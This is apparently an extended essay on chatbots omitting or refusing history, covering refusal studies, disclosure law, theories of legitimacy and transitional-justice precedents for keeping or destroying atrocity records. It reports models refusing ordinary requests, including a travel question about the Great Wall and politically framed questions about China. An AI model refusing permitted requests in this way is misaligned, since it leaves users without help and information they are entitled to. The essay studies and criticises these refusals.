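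A cleaner test is to change only the country in a request. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) did this with ten models and found that the Chinese ones were much more likely to refuse a political request about China than the same request about a foreign or fictional place. Inability is an unlikely reason, because a model that can help organise a rally in an invented country has the skill to help organise one in Beijing. The test can't show whether the refusal comes from the model's weights or from a filter around them. It also covers present-day political activity, which depends less on knowledge than questions about the past do.

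Not every model behaves this way. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 19 models on 50 well-documented claims critical of China, including one about the violent suppression of the 1989 protests, and ten of the models treated these claims much like any other political topic. The pattern also isn't confined to China. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT had very high refusal rates when asked in Russian about political figures. But the paper also counted some answers as refusals when a model only said it didn't know the person, which is a reason for caution about any percentage in this field.

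### Tests on other atrocities

Research on atrocities elsewhere measures errors more than refusals. Makhortykh and colleagues compared chatbots' answers about wartime Ukraine with accounts based on historians' work. Even the best combination of chatbot and language was accurate only about half the time. ChatGPT estimated that the Germans murdered 30,000 to 60,000 Jews at Babyn Yar in September 1941, when the established figure is about 33,000. The researchers recorded why chatbots failed to answer where they could. Bard's missing answers came from safeguards, while Bing Chat's came mostly from irrelevant replies, especially in Ukrainian. The researchers had no way to find out why other answers were wrong.

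In a larger study, *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) assembled 500 contested events from 45 countries and regions, each with a factual account and a documented distortion. They turned each event into 11 tasks, such as writing a museum label or a newspaper article. Three language models judged whether each answer was closer to the facts than to the distortion. On neutral prompts, 11 to 32 percent of the answers from five mid-sized models were not closer to the facts. When the prompt asked for the distorted version, 81 to 97 percent were not.

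One of their examples concerns the nuclear waste tank that exploded near Kyshtym in the Soviet Union in 1957. Asked for a museum label about a major Soviet industrial accident that year, a model described a dam breach that swept away villages and killed hundreds, with no mention of radiation. The model most likely didn't connect the vague request with Kyshtym or didn't know about it, so it is hard to see the omission as censorship.

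The study counts softened and incomplete accounts among its failures but doesn't test what caused them. The failure rates suggest that politics was not the main factor on neutral prompts. Mistral-7B, a small French model, did worst of the five, failing on 32 percent, while the Chinese model Qwen3-32B failed on 14 percent and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini on 12. Small differences mean little because no historians helped write the reference accounts and the judges were language models. The gap between Mistral and the others is larger, and a small model's limited knowledge could explain it.

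### How much do people rely on chatbots for the past?

Ablove and colleagues cite a figure of more than 600 million chatbot users in China alone in 2024, spread over 188 approved providers. But a count of users doesn't show how many of them ask about history, how often they believe the answer, or whether they look anywhere else. Makhortykh and colleagues point to the growing use of these tools in history teaching, which suggests some reliance on them but doesn't show how much.

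Verfassungsblog's *The Memory Machine* (2025) argues that heavy reliance on AI systems would narrow what societies remember. Models tend to produce the most probable wording, and so the dominant version of events. Users may mistake one system's answer for a consensus, and people who remember things differently may then keep quiet. Later models are trained on text that earlier ones generated, which reinforces the same version. Each step is plausible, but the essay offers no data on how far any of this has happened.

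Pan and Xu observe that people who ask a Chinese chatbot about Tiananmen often know the answer already and only want to see how it responds. A wrong or evasive answer does more harm to someone who knows little and asks in good faith, because that person has nothing to compare it with. Such users can also be refused help with questions that aren't political. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

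### What the public can see

Liu and colleagues point out that researchers can find and count deleted posts on social media, but only the person who asked sees a chatbot's refusal. If a record never entered the training data, there may be no visible sign that it is missing. The public therefore depends on what companies choose or have to disclose.

Some companies disclose almost nothing. When RSF asked the makers of the chatbots it had tested about their data sources and moderation, DeepSeek and Baidu didn't answer, and an Alibaba spokesperson said only that the company was working on its "governance capabilities". China's standard does give users some rights. A provider must publish a summary of the models and algorithms it uses, state the service's limitations, and offer a way to complain. It must also record how each source fared in the 5 percent test, and assessors are to check at least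 a tenth of those records. So each company ought to have a list of rejected sources, but the standard doesn't require it to show users that list.

Published usage policies are more common, but they mostly consist of general prohibitions. A historian can't tell from a ban on hateful content, for instance, whether a chatbot will quote the orders given to the killers in a massacre. Such rules have often led to undue restrictions on speech and access to information, according to The Future of Free Speech's *That Violates My Policies* (2025), which builds on the think tank's earlier reviews. By April 2025, the think tank saw signs that some models had become more open.

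Model cards, the documents that developers publish alongside a model, contain more detail. In the card for one of its 2026 models, NVIDIA states that it tested for unwanted bias only in English, and it lists training data generated with other companies' models, some of them Chinese. Ko found that this model judged statements about Taiwan very differently in simplified and traditional Chinese characters, but couldn't tell from the card whether any of that data was responsible, even though the list was unusually open.

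Since August 2025, Article 53 of the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. For models already on the market by then, developers have until August 2027. Under the European Commission's template, developers name the large public datasets they used and the top tenth of web domains by amount of text supplied, though smaller companies may list fewer domains. They also describe in general terms the steps they took to keep out illegal content.

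A summary like this could expose a large gap, such as the absence of every major newspaper from one country. It is much less useful for Selvany, because the archive's website may fall below the cut-off, and even if it is listed, nobody can tell whether a filter removed the survivors' testimony. A graphic account of a massacre isn't illegal, so the developer doesn't have to mention the filter under that heading either. The Memory Machine, written before the duty took effect, argued that the Act also gives individuals no way to contest a wrong answer. The survivors' grandchildren would need both a way to find out that the testimony is missing and someone obliged to respond when they object.

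## What makes a decision to remove history legitimate?

Whether anyone owes the survivors' grandchildren a response depends on whether a developer has to justify its choices to outsiders. Philosophers developed most theories of legitimacy for states, which can fine people, imprison them and send them to war. A company that runs a chatbot can't do any of this, and its executives might reasonably say it is a publisher.

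### The developer as editor

The editor of an encyclopaedia decides what goes into it. No town has a right to an entry, and nobody expects a hearing before the editor leaves Selvany out. A developer also has to select, and it seems odd to demand more of a company sorting trillions of tokens than of a publisher filling thirty volumes. Another good reason to leave editors alone is that the power to make a publisher include something tends to end up with the government. In 1974 the US Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised. China's rule that a chatbot must answer questions about "heroic martyrs" is a fair example of what compulsory inclusion can become.

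John Rawls's work on political legitimacy gives editors some support. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, Rawls (1997) asks judges, officials and candidates for office to defend their positions on fundamental political questions with reasons that other citizens could accept, but he doesn't ask this of civil society or of "media of any kind".

The philosopher Seth Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, argues that private power of this sort needs justifying. He treats chatbots, search engines and social networks as intermediaries, because people increasingly reach one another through them. On this view, a chatbot stands between a survivor who gave testimony and a student who asks about it, and the developer decides what gets through. The owner of an algorithmic system can affect a whole population and change course at will, as when Mark Zuckerberg decided to alter Facebook's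 news feed to reduce the spread of polarising posts. Laws and languages also shape what whole populations can do and think, but nobody can rewrite them overnight, while a matchmaker can change course at will but affects only a few couples.

Lazar thinks such power is suspect even when it does good, because it puts one party above the others and takes decisions about their shared life out of their hands. He would therefore ask what the power is for, how its holders use it, and who gave them the right. In his view, companies that "align" a model with human values address only its purpose. His example is Facebook's Oversight Board. Its rulings often seem reasonable and its procedures impeccable, yet it exists because the company unilaterally decided to create it, so it still lacks the authority to govern. (Lazar reserves the word "legitimacy" for how people use power, but he notes that most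 philosophers also use it for the right to hold power.)

His strictest standards apply only to governing, which he defines as settling, implementing and enforcing a community's norms. Blocking copyright infringement is governing, whereas targeting an advertisement is only influence. A developer that drops the Selvany testimony under a rule about violent content is governing, because it enforces a norm on everyone who uses the model, but a developer whose crawler never found the archive is not. This fits the distinction between removal and neglect fairly well, though a filter for "quality" could fall on either side, depending on what its designers count as quality.

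The comparison with an encyclopaedia also fails because a chatbot's omissions are harder to notice. Anyone can look up Selvany in the encyclopaedia's index and find it missing, and a reviewer can complain in print. A chatbot has no index, and its answers are private.

Lazar concedes that the stakes are lower than with a state, and that the standards should vary with the stakes. The developer of a cooking chatbot doesn't have to explain to anyone what history it leaves out. When hundreds of millions of people consult a chatbot, the editor argument is still a strong reason not to let governments dictate what it includes. It is a much weaker reason for the developer to keep its removals secret, because a developer that has to explain its omissions can still choose what to omit.

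### How the main theories would judge a hard case

Comparing the theories requires a hard case, because they would agree on an easy one, such as a dictator hiding a massacre. Suppose someone has attacked two families named in the Selvany testimony. The elected provincial council asks the developer of a popular chatbot to remove the whole testimony. The developer retrains its model without the testimony and tells nobody. There are no more attacks.

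*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two senses of legitimacy. An institution is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe it has the right to rule, and in the normative sense if it actually has that right. A company could therefore have a billion users who trust its chatbot and still lack the right to decide what history the chatbot forgets.

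**Consent.** John Locke made political authority depend on the consent of the people under it, given openly or tacitly (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Political Legitimacy*, 2010). The developer could argue that its users consented by accepting the terms of service and staying when they could have switched to a competitor. Lazar argues that staying means little without a reasonable alternative, and that a choice between two badly governed services authorises neither. One person's refusal may also change nothing. If a student switches chatbots and her classmates don't, she still grows up among people who have never heard of the killings.

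Besides, nobody can agree to lose something they don't know exists, and some of the survivors may never have used the chatbot. A consent theorist should therefore call the removal illegitimate, though the two families could agree to the removal of what they said. Locke wouldn't always have accepted even universal consent, because he thought no agreement could authorise a ruler to suspend natural law.

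In *The Problem of Authority*, Joseph Raz defends a "service conception" of authority, under which an authority is legitimate if people are "likely to better comply with the reasons which apply" to them by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. The council knows about threats that users are unaware of. If the removal keeps users from spreading names that could get people killed, it helps them do what they already had reason to do. Raz's theory is therefore the most favourable to the council.

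Raz's account supports removal less than it first seems to. Users also have reason to believe the truth about Selvany, and removing true testimony can't help them do that, although removing a forged document might. Raz adds that getting the question right must matter more than deciding it for oneself, and people may well want to make up their own minds about their region's past. They must also be able to know that the authority meets his conditions, which rules out a secret removal. But Placani (2021) gives reasons to doubt that people can realistically satisfy this last requirement. A follower of Raz who dropped it for that reason would have a much weaker case against a secret but beneficial removal.

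Raz wrote about directives, such as a teacher setting homework, which give people a reason to act. A developer who removes testimony issues no directive, because users are told nothing and never come across the testimony. Lazar illustrates the problem with Pre-Emptopolis, an imaginary online world whose designers have made every forbidden act impossible. Nobody there needs to obey anything, yet it is obviously fair to ask what gives the designers the right to decide what is possible. Lazar concludes that theories built around obedience are incomplete.

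**Public justification.** Rawls holds that people who propose terms of cooperation must think it reasonable for others to accept them as free and equal citizens. It isn't enough for others to understand the reasons; in his example, Servetus could understand why Calvin wanted to burn him at the stake. This requirement may not apply to the developer, as a kind of medium, but the council is a public body, and access to the record of a massacre by soldiers is plausibly a matter of basic justice. The survivors' grandchildren could accept the danger of reprisals as a reason to remove two families' names, but hardly as a reason to remove the account of who gave the orders.

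A broader version of the idea would also cover the developer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* describes a requirement that rules be justifiable to everyone over whom they claim authority. Lazar thinks this requirement is harder for a developer to meet than for a legislature. A legislature can leave Selvany out of the law and let people argue about it. A developer that knows about the testimony has to keep it or drop it, and either choice expresses a judgement.

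**Democratic procedure.** Thomas Christiano argues in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that when people disagree, having an equal say in the decision lets them see that their society treats them as equals. Anyone who overrides the result puts their own judgement above everyone else's. This gives the council's decision some weight, but Christiano also thinks a majority loses its authority when it denies other people that public equality. A majority that removes a minority's dead from the record comes close to doing so.

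David Estlund's *Democratic Authority*, also from 2008, gives more weight to the quality of decisions. Estlund denies that expertise alone entitles anyone to rule, because others can reasonably dispute who the experts are. He thinks democratic procedures have authority partly because they tend to produce better decisions than chance would. On this view, knowing the most wouldn't by itself entitle a committee of historians to decide for everyone.

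Both theories require an electorate, and the council has the wrong one because it answers to a single province, while the chatbot's users may live in a hundred countries. Lazar says that an institution's authorisation seems morally irrelevant to people who don't belong to it. A global vote wouldn't necessarily help. The philosopher Fabienne Peter considers democratic decisions that don't match what there is most reason to do, and argues that legitimacy doesn't depend only on respect for the citizens' will. A vote on whether the Selvany killings happened would illustrate her point.

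The World Trade Organization has no electorate, though its rules affect billions of people. Buchanan and Keohane propose a standard for such institutions that requires more than state consent but less democracy than is expected of a state. It includes the continuing consent of democratic states, respect for basic human rights, and better results than the available alternatives. An institution should also follow its own rules and give outsiders enough information to contest what it does. Keohane later adapted the approach to settings that lack both strong government and a genuine democratic public, a description that reasonably fits a chatbot's user base.

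By this standard, the developer would have to disclose the removal and apply its published policy, but it wouldn't need to hold a vote. The analogy is imperfect because states created the WTO and can leave it, whereas no state agreed to a developer's choice of training data.

**Accountability for reasonableness.** Norman Daniels and James Sabin had private organisations in mind from the start. In the 1990s they asked when a health insurer could legitimately refuse to pay for a treatment, given that people disagree about medical priorities. They set four conditions:

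- The organisation makes its decisions and the grounds for them public.
- The grounds are ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant.
- People can challenge a decision, and the organisation can revise it in the light of new evidence or arguments.
- Regulation, voluntary or public, ensures that the organisation meets the other conditions.

The council's concern for the witnesses is clearly relevant, but the removal still fails because nobody published the decision or its grounds and nobody outside could challenge it. The developer could correct these faults without giving up the decision, which makes this the most practical of the theories for a private company. Lazar would find the theory too generous, since nobody outside the company gave it the right to decide. Another objection is that scarcity justifies many of the limits in health care. An insurer has to refuse some treatments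 to pay for others, but no developer has to drop the Selvany testimony to make room for something else. Daniels and Sabin also rely on agreement about who counts as fair-minded, which is a large part of the dispute when a massacre is contested.

### What do the living owe the past?

All these theories are about people who can consent, vote or complain. The 140 dead of Selvany can't do any of these things, and neither can anyone born next century. Writers on memory have tried to say what the living owe both groups.

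In *The Ethics of Memory* (2002), the Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit ties most duties to remember to what he calls thick relations, such as family, friendship or nationality. On this view, the grandchildren have a duty to remember Selvany that a stranger on another continent mostly lacks. Humanity as a whole ought to remember only radical evil, meaning crimes that attack the idea of a shared humanity. This is realistic about how people remember, but if the victims' claim depends on someone close to them, killers who leave no relatives alive also remove the people with the strongest duty to remember. Margalit's exception covers genocide, but it is unclear whether it covers the killing of 140 people in one town.

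Jeffrey Blustein's *The Moral Demands of Memory* (2008) bases the duty to remember less on close relationships. It treats remembering as part of taking responsibility for a past wrong and as something people can owe to the dead themselves. It is hard to say where this duty ends, since no society can actively remember everyone its soldiers have killed. A duty that nobody could fulfil gives a developer little guidance on which records to keep.

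A duty not to remove history is different from a duty to remember it, and much easier to fulfil. A developer can meet it by keeping the testimony in its training data, without having to commemorate anybody. Margalit's and Blustein's arguments support at least this duty not to make remembrance harder for the people who want it.

David Rieff, who reported on the war in Bosnia, argues in *In Praise of Forgetting* (2016) that remembering is not generally good, because collective memory often keeps grievances alive and supplies reasons for the next war. He acknowledges that forgetting is unjust to the victims, but thinks that peace sometimes matters more. His argument strongly supports the council's position. The objection is that imposed silence usually suits the perpetrators, and that without a record people have less evidence to counter rumours. In Selvany, the families who hate each other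 learned about the killings from their parents, so removing the testimony from a chatbot would leave their grievance intact and take away the evidence that might correct it.

Paul Ricoeur's *Memory, History, Forgetting*, published in French in 2000, distinguishes forgetting through the destruction of traces from forgetting in which the past remains in reserve and can return. Retraining a model without a record resembles the destruction of traces within that model, while an output filter leaves the past in reserve. Ricoeur is suspicious of amnesties that command people to forget, because they imitate forgiveness without its substance. Forgiveness needs memory, since nobody can forgive a wrong they don't know about. But a society may need a settlement long before anyone is ready to forgive, and in Selvany the people with the best claim to grant forgiveness are dead. Ricoeur's ideal therefore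 offers almost no practical guidance to a council facing reprisals next week.

In a 2008 article, the anthropologist Paul Connerton objected to the habit of treating all forgetting as failure and described seven types. Repressive erasure is the one people usually fear, in which a regime destroys the traces of its opponents. Prescriptive forgetting is also an act of the state, but people believe it to be in the interest of all parties to a past conflict, so the state can acknowledge it openly. Connerton's other types are:

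- discarding memories that serve no purpose in a new identity;
- losing what a society doesn't consider important, as when genealogies omit the mother's line;
- discarding information because there is too much of it;
- the constant replacement of products in a consumer economy;
- the silence of people who feel humiliated, such as the citizens of a defeated country.

A developer that thins out trillions of tokens resembles a society discarding surplus information. The council would call the removal prescriptive forgetting, while the grandchildren would call it repressive erasure. Connerton's scheme describes kinds of forgetting without ranking them, so each side can choose the label it prefers. This is the scheme's main weakness as a guide to action, but one of his distinctions is still useful here. If the council couldn't have announced the removal to all the families involved, it probably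 wasn't acting in the interest of them all.

### People who can't take part

Öhman (2025), in *Wherever there is AI there is memory*, worries that the dead may already have too much power. He compares training to oil refining. Petrol comes from organisms that died long ago, and a model's abilities come from traces people left behind, so in his view a model is the past acting in the present. He warns of a "tyranny of the past", using courts as his example. Following the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, he likens judges to novelists who write successive chapters of one book. Each has to fit in with the earlier chapters but also decide how the story continues. If judges increasingly rely on systems trained on old rulings, the past ends up interpreting itself, which Öhman considers bad even if the rulings are accurate and unbiased.

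An author in Dworkin's novel can only judge how much weight to give an awkward chapter after reading it. Removing the Selvany testimony would take that judgement away from millions of readers and leave it with a council and a developer, even if it seems to give the living back some control. It would also favour some of the dead over others. The regimental chronicle, with its euphemism about "pacification", would still be in the training data, so the soldiers' version would gain influence at the villagers' expense.

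Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can wrong the dead. Some hold that people have interests that continue after death, for example in how others remember them, and sceptics reply that a person who no longer exists can't be harmed. The case for protecting testimony doesn't depend on who is right. The survivors who spoke to the schoolteacher presumably expected their account to outlast them. If developers and councils can quietly discard such accounts, people alive now will have less reason to give them.

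Future generations will exist, so their claim is less mysterious, but nobody can ask them what they want. Rawls describes citizens as cooperating "over generations", which suggests that people born later should also be able to accept the reasons for a removal. Their interests are hard to predict, and a record that looks trivial or dangerous today may matter a great deal to them. The safest way to respect their judgement is to keep the records so that they can decide for themselves what matters.

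### Six tests for a removal

These arguments support six tests: a mandate, public reasons, notice and a hearing for the people affected, an independent appeal, no more removal than the aim requires, and a way to reverse the decision. No single theory supports all six, and for each test at least one theory gives grounds to reject it. The tests apply to rules as well as to single decisions. A developer can't notify everybody whose page a filter discards, but it can publish the filter's criteria and listen to people who show how the filter has affected their history.

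Whoever orders a removal should have a **mandate**, meaning they can point to a source for their power that the affected people have some reason to recognise, such as a law or an agreement with the community concerned. Without this test, an excellent procedure could hide that someone appointed himself, which is Lazar's complaint about the Oversight Board. The council's mandate to protect people in its province doesn't extend to deciding what readers abroad may learn. Raz's followers would reject the test because they think an authority that serves people well enough doesn't need to be appointed. Daniels and Sabin wouldn't insist on it either, and a developer that regards itself as an editor would say that owning the model is a sufficient mandate.

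The decision-maker should publicly state what kind of material it is removing and why, in terms that people on different sides could accept as relevant. MINT Lab's *New Draft*, a summary of another paper by Lazar, explains the underlying requirement that reasonably competent members of a community must be able to determine whether power over them is legitimate. Lazar also points out why this takes deliberate effort with AI. A law has to be public to work, since people can't follow a rule they've never heard of, but a removal works just as well, and often better, if nobody hears of it.

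Publishing the reasons is risky, because an announcement about the two families could lead their attackers to them. The council could still have announced that it was withholding the names of living witnesses for their safety. A follower of Thomas Hobbes would see no need even for that announcement. The Stanford Encyclopedia explains that for Hobbes a sovereign remains legitimate as long as he protects his subjects, with no further conditions.

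**Notice and a hearing.** The people with most at stake should learn of a planned removal in time to object. In Selvany's case, they include the threatened families, the survivors' descendants, the archive and anyone the testimony accuses. They know things that the council and the developer don't. For instance, they might know that the names already appear on a war memorial, in which case removing them would protect nobody. Someone has to speak for the dead, and the archive could do so, though imperfectly. A strict consent theorist might object that users who accepted the terms of service have no further claim to a hearing. For Raz, a hearing is worth holding only if it leads to better decisions, which it probably would here.

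The stronger objection is that hearings take time, and nobody should have to wait for one with attackers at the door. Lazar accepts that a grave emergency can sometimes justify unaccountable power, but thinks such cases should be rare. A temporary block followed by a prompt hearing would have protected the families without settling the matter permanently.

A decision to remove history should be open to independent appeal, because the developer and the council shouldn't have the last word on whether they made a mistake. An appeal corrects errors and gives the people affected some power over those who decided, which Lazar values as a matter of equality. The obvious democratic objection is that an unelected panel could overrule an elected council. Christiano's own limit on majorities partly answers this, since a minority whose equal standing is at issue can't rely on the majority to judge its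 complaint. The appeal body also needs a mandate, which it doesn't really have if the developer creates it, pays it and can dissolve it.

**A legitimate decision removes no more than its aim requires.** The council wanted to protect two families, but it asked for the removal of everything the survivors had said. Removing the names would have been enough, and a filter on questions about the families might have been enough for a while. Lazar argues that there is no point in asking whether a good aim outweighs the objections to power if someone could reasonably have met those objections. The same reasoning applies to removing more than necessary. Rinberg and colleagues measured damage to neighbouring subjects, which makes this test more important for AI than for a library.

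"Least" has to mean the least that works, and for a person like Dorian that may be more than a filter. Someone who believes in pure majority rule would reject the test, because on that view a majority may remove as much as it likes if the vote is fair.

**The decision should be reversible.** Someone outside the developer should keep the removed material and the reasons for removing it, and the decision should come up for review after a fixed time. The threat to the two families will end one day, and the council may turn out to have been wrong about its cause. Reversibility matters even more for the dead and the unborn, who couldn't take part in the decision. Later generations can restore a record if somebody has kept it.

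People with a personal claim to be forgotten have the most reason to resist this test. They can argue that if consent is what justifies holding their data, withdrawing it should be enough to have the data removed. Rieff's readers might add that a community can't put a conflict behind it while the file can still be reopened. Both objections have some force when the material concerns a living person's private life, but much less when it is the only account of how 140 people died.

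## Who decides about records of atrocity after a conflict or dictatorship?

A government that comes to power after a war or a dictatorship inherits the old regime's files. In many countries, officials, judges and victims' groups have had to decide whether to keep records such as the secret police's card index, who may read them, and what to do with the testimony that victims give later. They often did so while perpetrators still held power or influence. Their decisions show how some of the six tests work in practice.

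### The right to truth

In the 1970s, soldiers and police in Argentina and Chile abducted thousands of people and denied holding them. Relatives wanted to know whether the missing were dead and where the bodies were. Demands like theirs, often made where an amnesty had ruled out a trial, led international courts and UN bodies to recognise a right to truth. This right entitles victims, families and society to know what happened in grave human rights violations. A 2006 UN convention made it a treaty right for enforced disappearances in the states that have joined.

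The fullest description of what the right requires is in a set of UN principles against impunity, the failure to hold perpetrators to account. The French judge Louis Joinet presented them in 1997, and the American legal scholar Diane Orentlicher updated them in 2005. They aren't a treaty, so they don't bind states by themselves, but courts and truth commissions often rely on them.

Under the principles, victims and their families have a right to learn how a crime happened and what became of the dead or missing, no matter how long ago it was or whether anyone goes on trial. A whole people also has a right to know about past atrocities and why they happened. This helps with the difficulty in Margalit's account of memory, because the public's right remains even when the killers have left no relatives alive to ask for the truth.

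The state has a matching duty to preserve memory. It must keep archives and other evidence of violations and help the public learn about them, partly to make denial harder. Some governments also punish denial, which is more contentious. The principles call for penalties against anyone who removes, destroys, hides or falsifies such archives, especially to shield perpetrators. Victims need access to the archives to claim their rights, accused people need it for their defence, and historians should have it within limits that protect privacy and safety.

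These duties fall on states. If a public archive holds the Selvany testimony, officials who burned the testimony would clearly violate the principles. A developer isn't a state, and if it drops the testimony from its training data, the archive still has the original. A government that ordered the developer to drop it would fail in its duty to help the public learn, but the principles apply only by analogy to a developer acting alone.

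They also protect people whose names appear in the files. Anyone may find out whether a state archive names them and may challenge what it contains. The archivist then keeps the disputed document, links it to the person's reply, and provides both together. An innocent man named on the forged list of informers from Selvany could attach proof of the forgery, and every later reader would see it. Historians could still study who forged the list and why. The man might reasonably prefer deletion, since some readers will remember the accusation and forget the reply.

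Before a truth commission names a perpetrator, it must try to corroborate the accusation and let the person answer it, at a hearing or in writing. In 1997 South Africa's highest appeal court held that the country's Truth and Reconciliation Commission had to give two former police officers proper notice before it heard evidence implicating them. The following year, the former president F. W. de Klerk went to court over a finding about him, and the commission published its report with the passage blacked out. These requirements are fair to people who are wrongly accused, but they will most benefit those who can afford good lawyers.

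Under the principles, a commission should also tell witnesses beforehand how it may disclose their testimony, and it must protect the identity of anyone to whom it promised confidentiality. The principles therefore support both preserving testimony and keeping promises to witnesses, but they contain no clear rule for cases where a promise of secrecy seems to require destroying the testimony.

### Athens and Spain

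Many societies have chosen silence about past atrocities. After Athens lost its war with Sparta in 404 BC, oligarchs known as the Thirty seized power and killed about 1,500 people, according to ancient estimates. The democrats fought their way back, and in 403 the Athenians swore not to recall past wrongs. In practice, this mostly barred citizens from prosecuting one another for what they had done under the Thirty. The amnesty covered the Thirty and some senior officials only if they submitted to an examination of their conduct. The *Constitution of the Athenians*, attributed to Aristotle, reports that the council executed one returning democrat without trial for breaking the agreement.

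The oath restricted what people could do with the past but didn't erase the record of it. Xenophon wrote a history of the Thirty's rule, and speakers in court kept bringing up what their opponents had done under it. The Athenians had gone further two years earlier, when they restored civic rights to citizens who had lost them. According to the orator Andocides, they also ordered the destruction of the records of those penalties, including any copies. Destroying such records frees the people named in them, but it would mainly help the murderers if the records listed murder victims.

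Athens is a good example for anyone who argues, like Rieff, that peace can require silence, because its democracy lasted eighty more years without another oligarchic coup. But the side that had suffered most had also won, and the worst offenders did not automatically go free. Athenians in 403 had also lived through the events themselves. People give up much less by agreeing not to mention something they all remember than by agreeing to keep their grandchildren from finding out about it.

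Spain came closer to the latter. Francisco Franco, who had won the civil war of 1936–39 and ruled as dictator, died in 1975. Two years later, a newly elected parliament passed an amnesty that covered the regime's opponents as well as officials who had violated people's rights. The left had campaigned for an amnesty because it wanted its prisoners freed, and the main parties tacitly agreed to keep the war and the dictatorship out of politics. Many Spaniards feared another war, and an attempted coup in 1981 suggests they had some reason to.

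The silence was unequal from the start, because Franco's government had spent decades honouring its own dead while many of its victims lay in unmarked graves. In 2008 the judge Baltasar Garzón put the number of people who had disappeared in the war and under the dictatorship at more than 114,000. Their relatives had never had a separate say in whether to stop talking about them. In *The Spanish Holocaust* (2012), the historian Paul Preston describes how police and prison archives disappeared around the time of the transition. Some were deliberately destroyed, and some town councils sold their papers for recycling.

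Later parliaments changed course. The Historical Memory Law of 2007 declared the sentences of Franco's political courts illegitimate, supported families searching for graves and created a national document centre in Salamanca, but it left the families to lead the search. The Democratic Memory Law of 2022 made the state responsible for finding the missing, declared those sentences void, provided for a DNA bank to identify remains and recognised a right to truth. Parliament kept the 1977 amnesty, but the 2022 law requires courts to interpret it in line with international law.

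Spain ended much of its silence after more than thirty years but kept the amnesty. It could do this only where bones and papers had survived. No law can restore a prison register that a town council sold for pulp, which is a strong practical reason to decide whether to keep silent separately from whether to destroy records.

### What Canada promised survivors

Neither settlement asked each victim what should happen to their own testimony, but Canada did, at least formally. From the 1860s to the 1990s, Canada required more than 150,000 First Nations, Inuit and Métis children to attend residential schools, which religious organisations ran and the government funded. Staff and others abused thousands of them physically, emotionally and sexually. Survivors sued, and a 2006 settlement gave them two separate places to tell their stories, with many able to use both. They could speak to a Truth and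 Reconciliation Commission, which was meant to build a historical record, or claim compensation for serious abuse through the confidential Independent Assessment Process (IAP).

An IAP claimant wrote a first-person account with dates, places and details of the alleged abuser, which went to the government and the church that had run the school. If they didn't settle, an adjudicator questioned the claimant in a closed hearing, and everyone present signed a confidentiality agreement. *Resolution calls for AFN to reverse position in IAP court case* (Walker, 2026) reports that more than 38,000 survivors applied and that adjudicators found nearly 90 percent of the allegations credible. The files therefore add to what the commission heard, because they contain accounts that adjudicators tested and the other side could answer.

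During the process, the commission and the IAP's chief adjudicator asked an Ontario court what should happen to the files afterwards. In 2014 Justice Paul Perell ordered the files destroyed after a period in which survivors could choose to preserve their own. An appeal court largely agreed but modified the order, and the Supreme Court of Canada unanimously upheld the modified version in *Canada (Attorney General) v. Fontaine* (2017).

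The federal government had argued that the files should be preserved. It held copies and considered them government records, which nobody may legally destroy without the national archivist's consent. It also said that it might need them to defend itself against later claims, and that commemoration was one of the settlement's aims. The judges replied that the courts supervising the settlement could decide what happened to the files whether or not they were government records. They thought the settlement already protected the government against further claims, and that a compensation process didn't also have to serve commemoration.

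The National Centre for Truth and Reconciliation, which keeps the commission's records, argued that destroying the files would deprive later generations of knowledge they needed to heal. It said the wounds were still too raw for anyone to judge how valuable the files would become. This is a version of the argument that people alive today should leave future generations able to decide for themselves. The judges found it irrelevant to what the parties had agreed, though they didn't say it was wrong, and refused to "conscript the stories of survivors" for public education.

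On the other side, the chief adjudicator, lawyers for claimants, several Catholic organisations and the Assembly of First Nations, which represents First Nations chiefs across the country, argued that survivors had spoken because they had been promised confidentiality. The Supreme Court agreed that the IAP couldn't have worked without that promise. The judges thought ordinary privacy law was too weak, because its protection ends 20 years after a person's death and an alleged abuser might use it to request information about the accuser.

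The Catholic organisations had an additional interest because some of the accused had worked for them. In the appeal court, they argued that a survivor should need the consent of other affected people to archive a file. The court rejected this argument, so alleged abusers and churches can't veto preservation. Staff do remove information that identifies other people before a file goes to the archive. This protects innocent third parties but may make the record less useful as evidence against perpetrators.

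The Supreme Court conceded that the settlement's wording left real doubt about what would finally happen to the files. An official guide told claimants that the government kept such information in the National Archives for 30 years and that only the national archivist could destroy government records. The judges gave this no weight because the guide wasn't part of the settlement, warned readers that the official text took precedence, and had apparently copied the passage from an earlier scheme. One appeal judge, Robert Sharpe, disagreed and considered the files government records that had to go through the archivist. A survivor filling in the form was surely more likely to read the guide than the legal schedules.

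Many claimants, however, almost certainly dreaded exposure. Keating, an adjudicator who presided over more than 500 hearings, told Windspeaker that some people were physically sick at the thought of their community or family finding out. Keating believed all of them would have wanted their records destroyed. This is firsthand evidence, though it is one adjudicator's impression of what people wanted years ago rather than a survey.

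### Destroy or seal?

The judges accepted that no solution would respect everybody's wishes, but concluded that destroying files some survivors would have preserved was "a lesser injustice" than disclosing files most had expected to stay confidential. But an archive can also keep a file without letting anyone read it. In the Standing Senate Committee on Indigenous Peoples' *Evidence* (2026), Raymond Frogner, the centre's head of archives, argued that archivists have closed sensitive records for generations and could do the same here. He added that no Canadian archivist had testified in the original case.

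At the same hearing, Michael DeGagné, co-chair of the National Council for Reconciliation, defended the promise. He said many survivors would never have spoken if they had thought their accounts might become public, so Canada is about to lose testimony it would not have had without the promise. He blamed the people who designed the process for not asking each survivor at the start whether an account might be released after 20 years with the family's agreement. He also doubted that the files would add much to the testimony available elsewhere.

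Sealing the records would address most of the fear of exposure, though they could still leak. It wouldn't fully satisfy the claim to control, because someone who told an adjudicator about childhood rape, on the understanding that it would go no further, didn't consent to a historian reading it in 2127. Still, the case for destruction would have been harder to win if the court had weighed it against long-term sealing instead of disclosure. The Assembly of First Nations' own fallback, if the courts decided on preservation, was to redact the files and seal them for at least 100 years.

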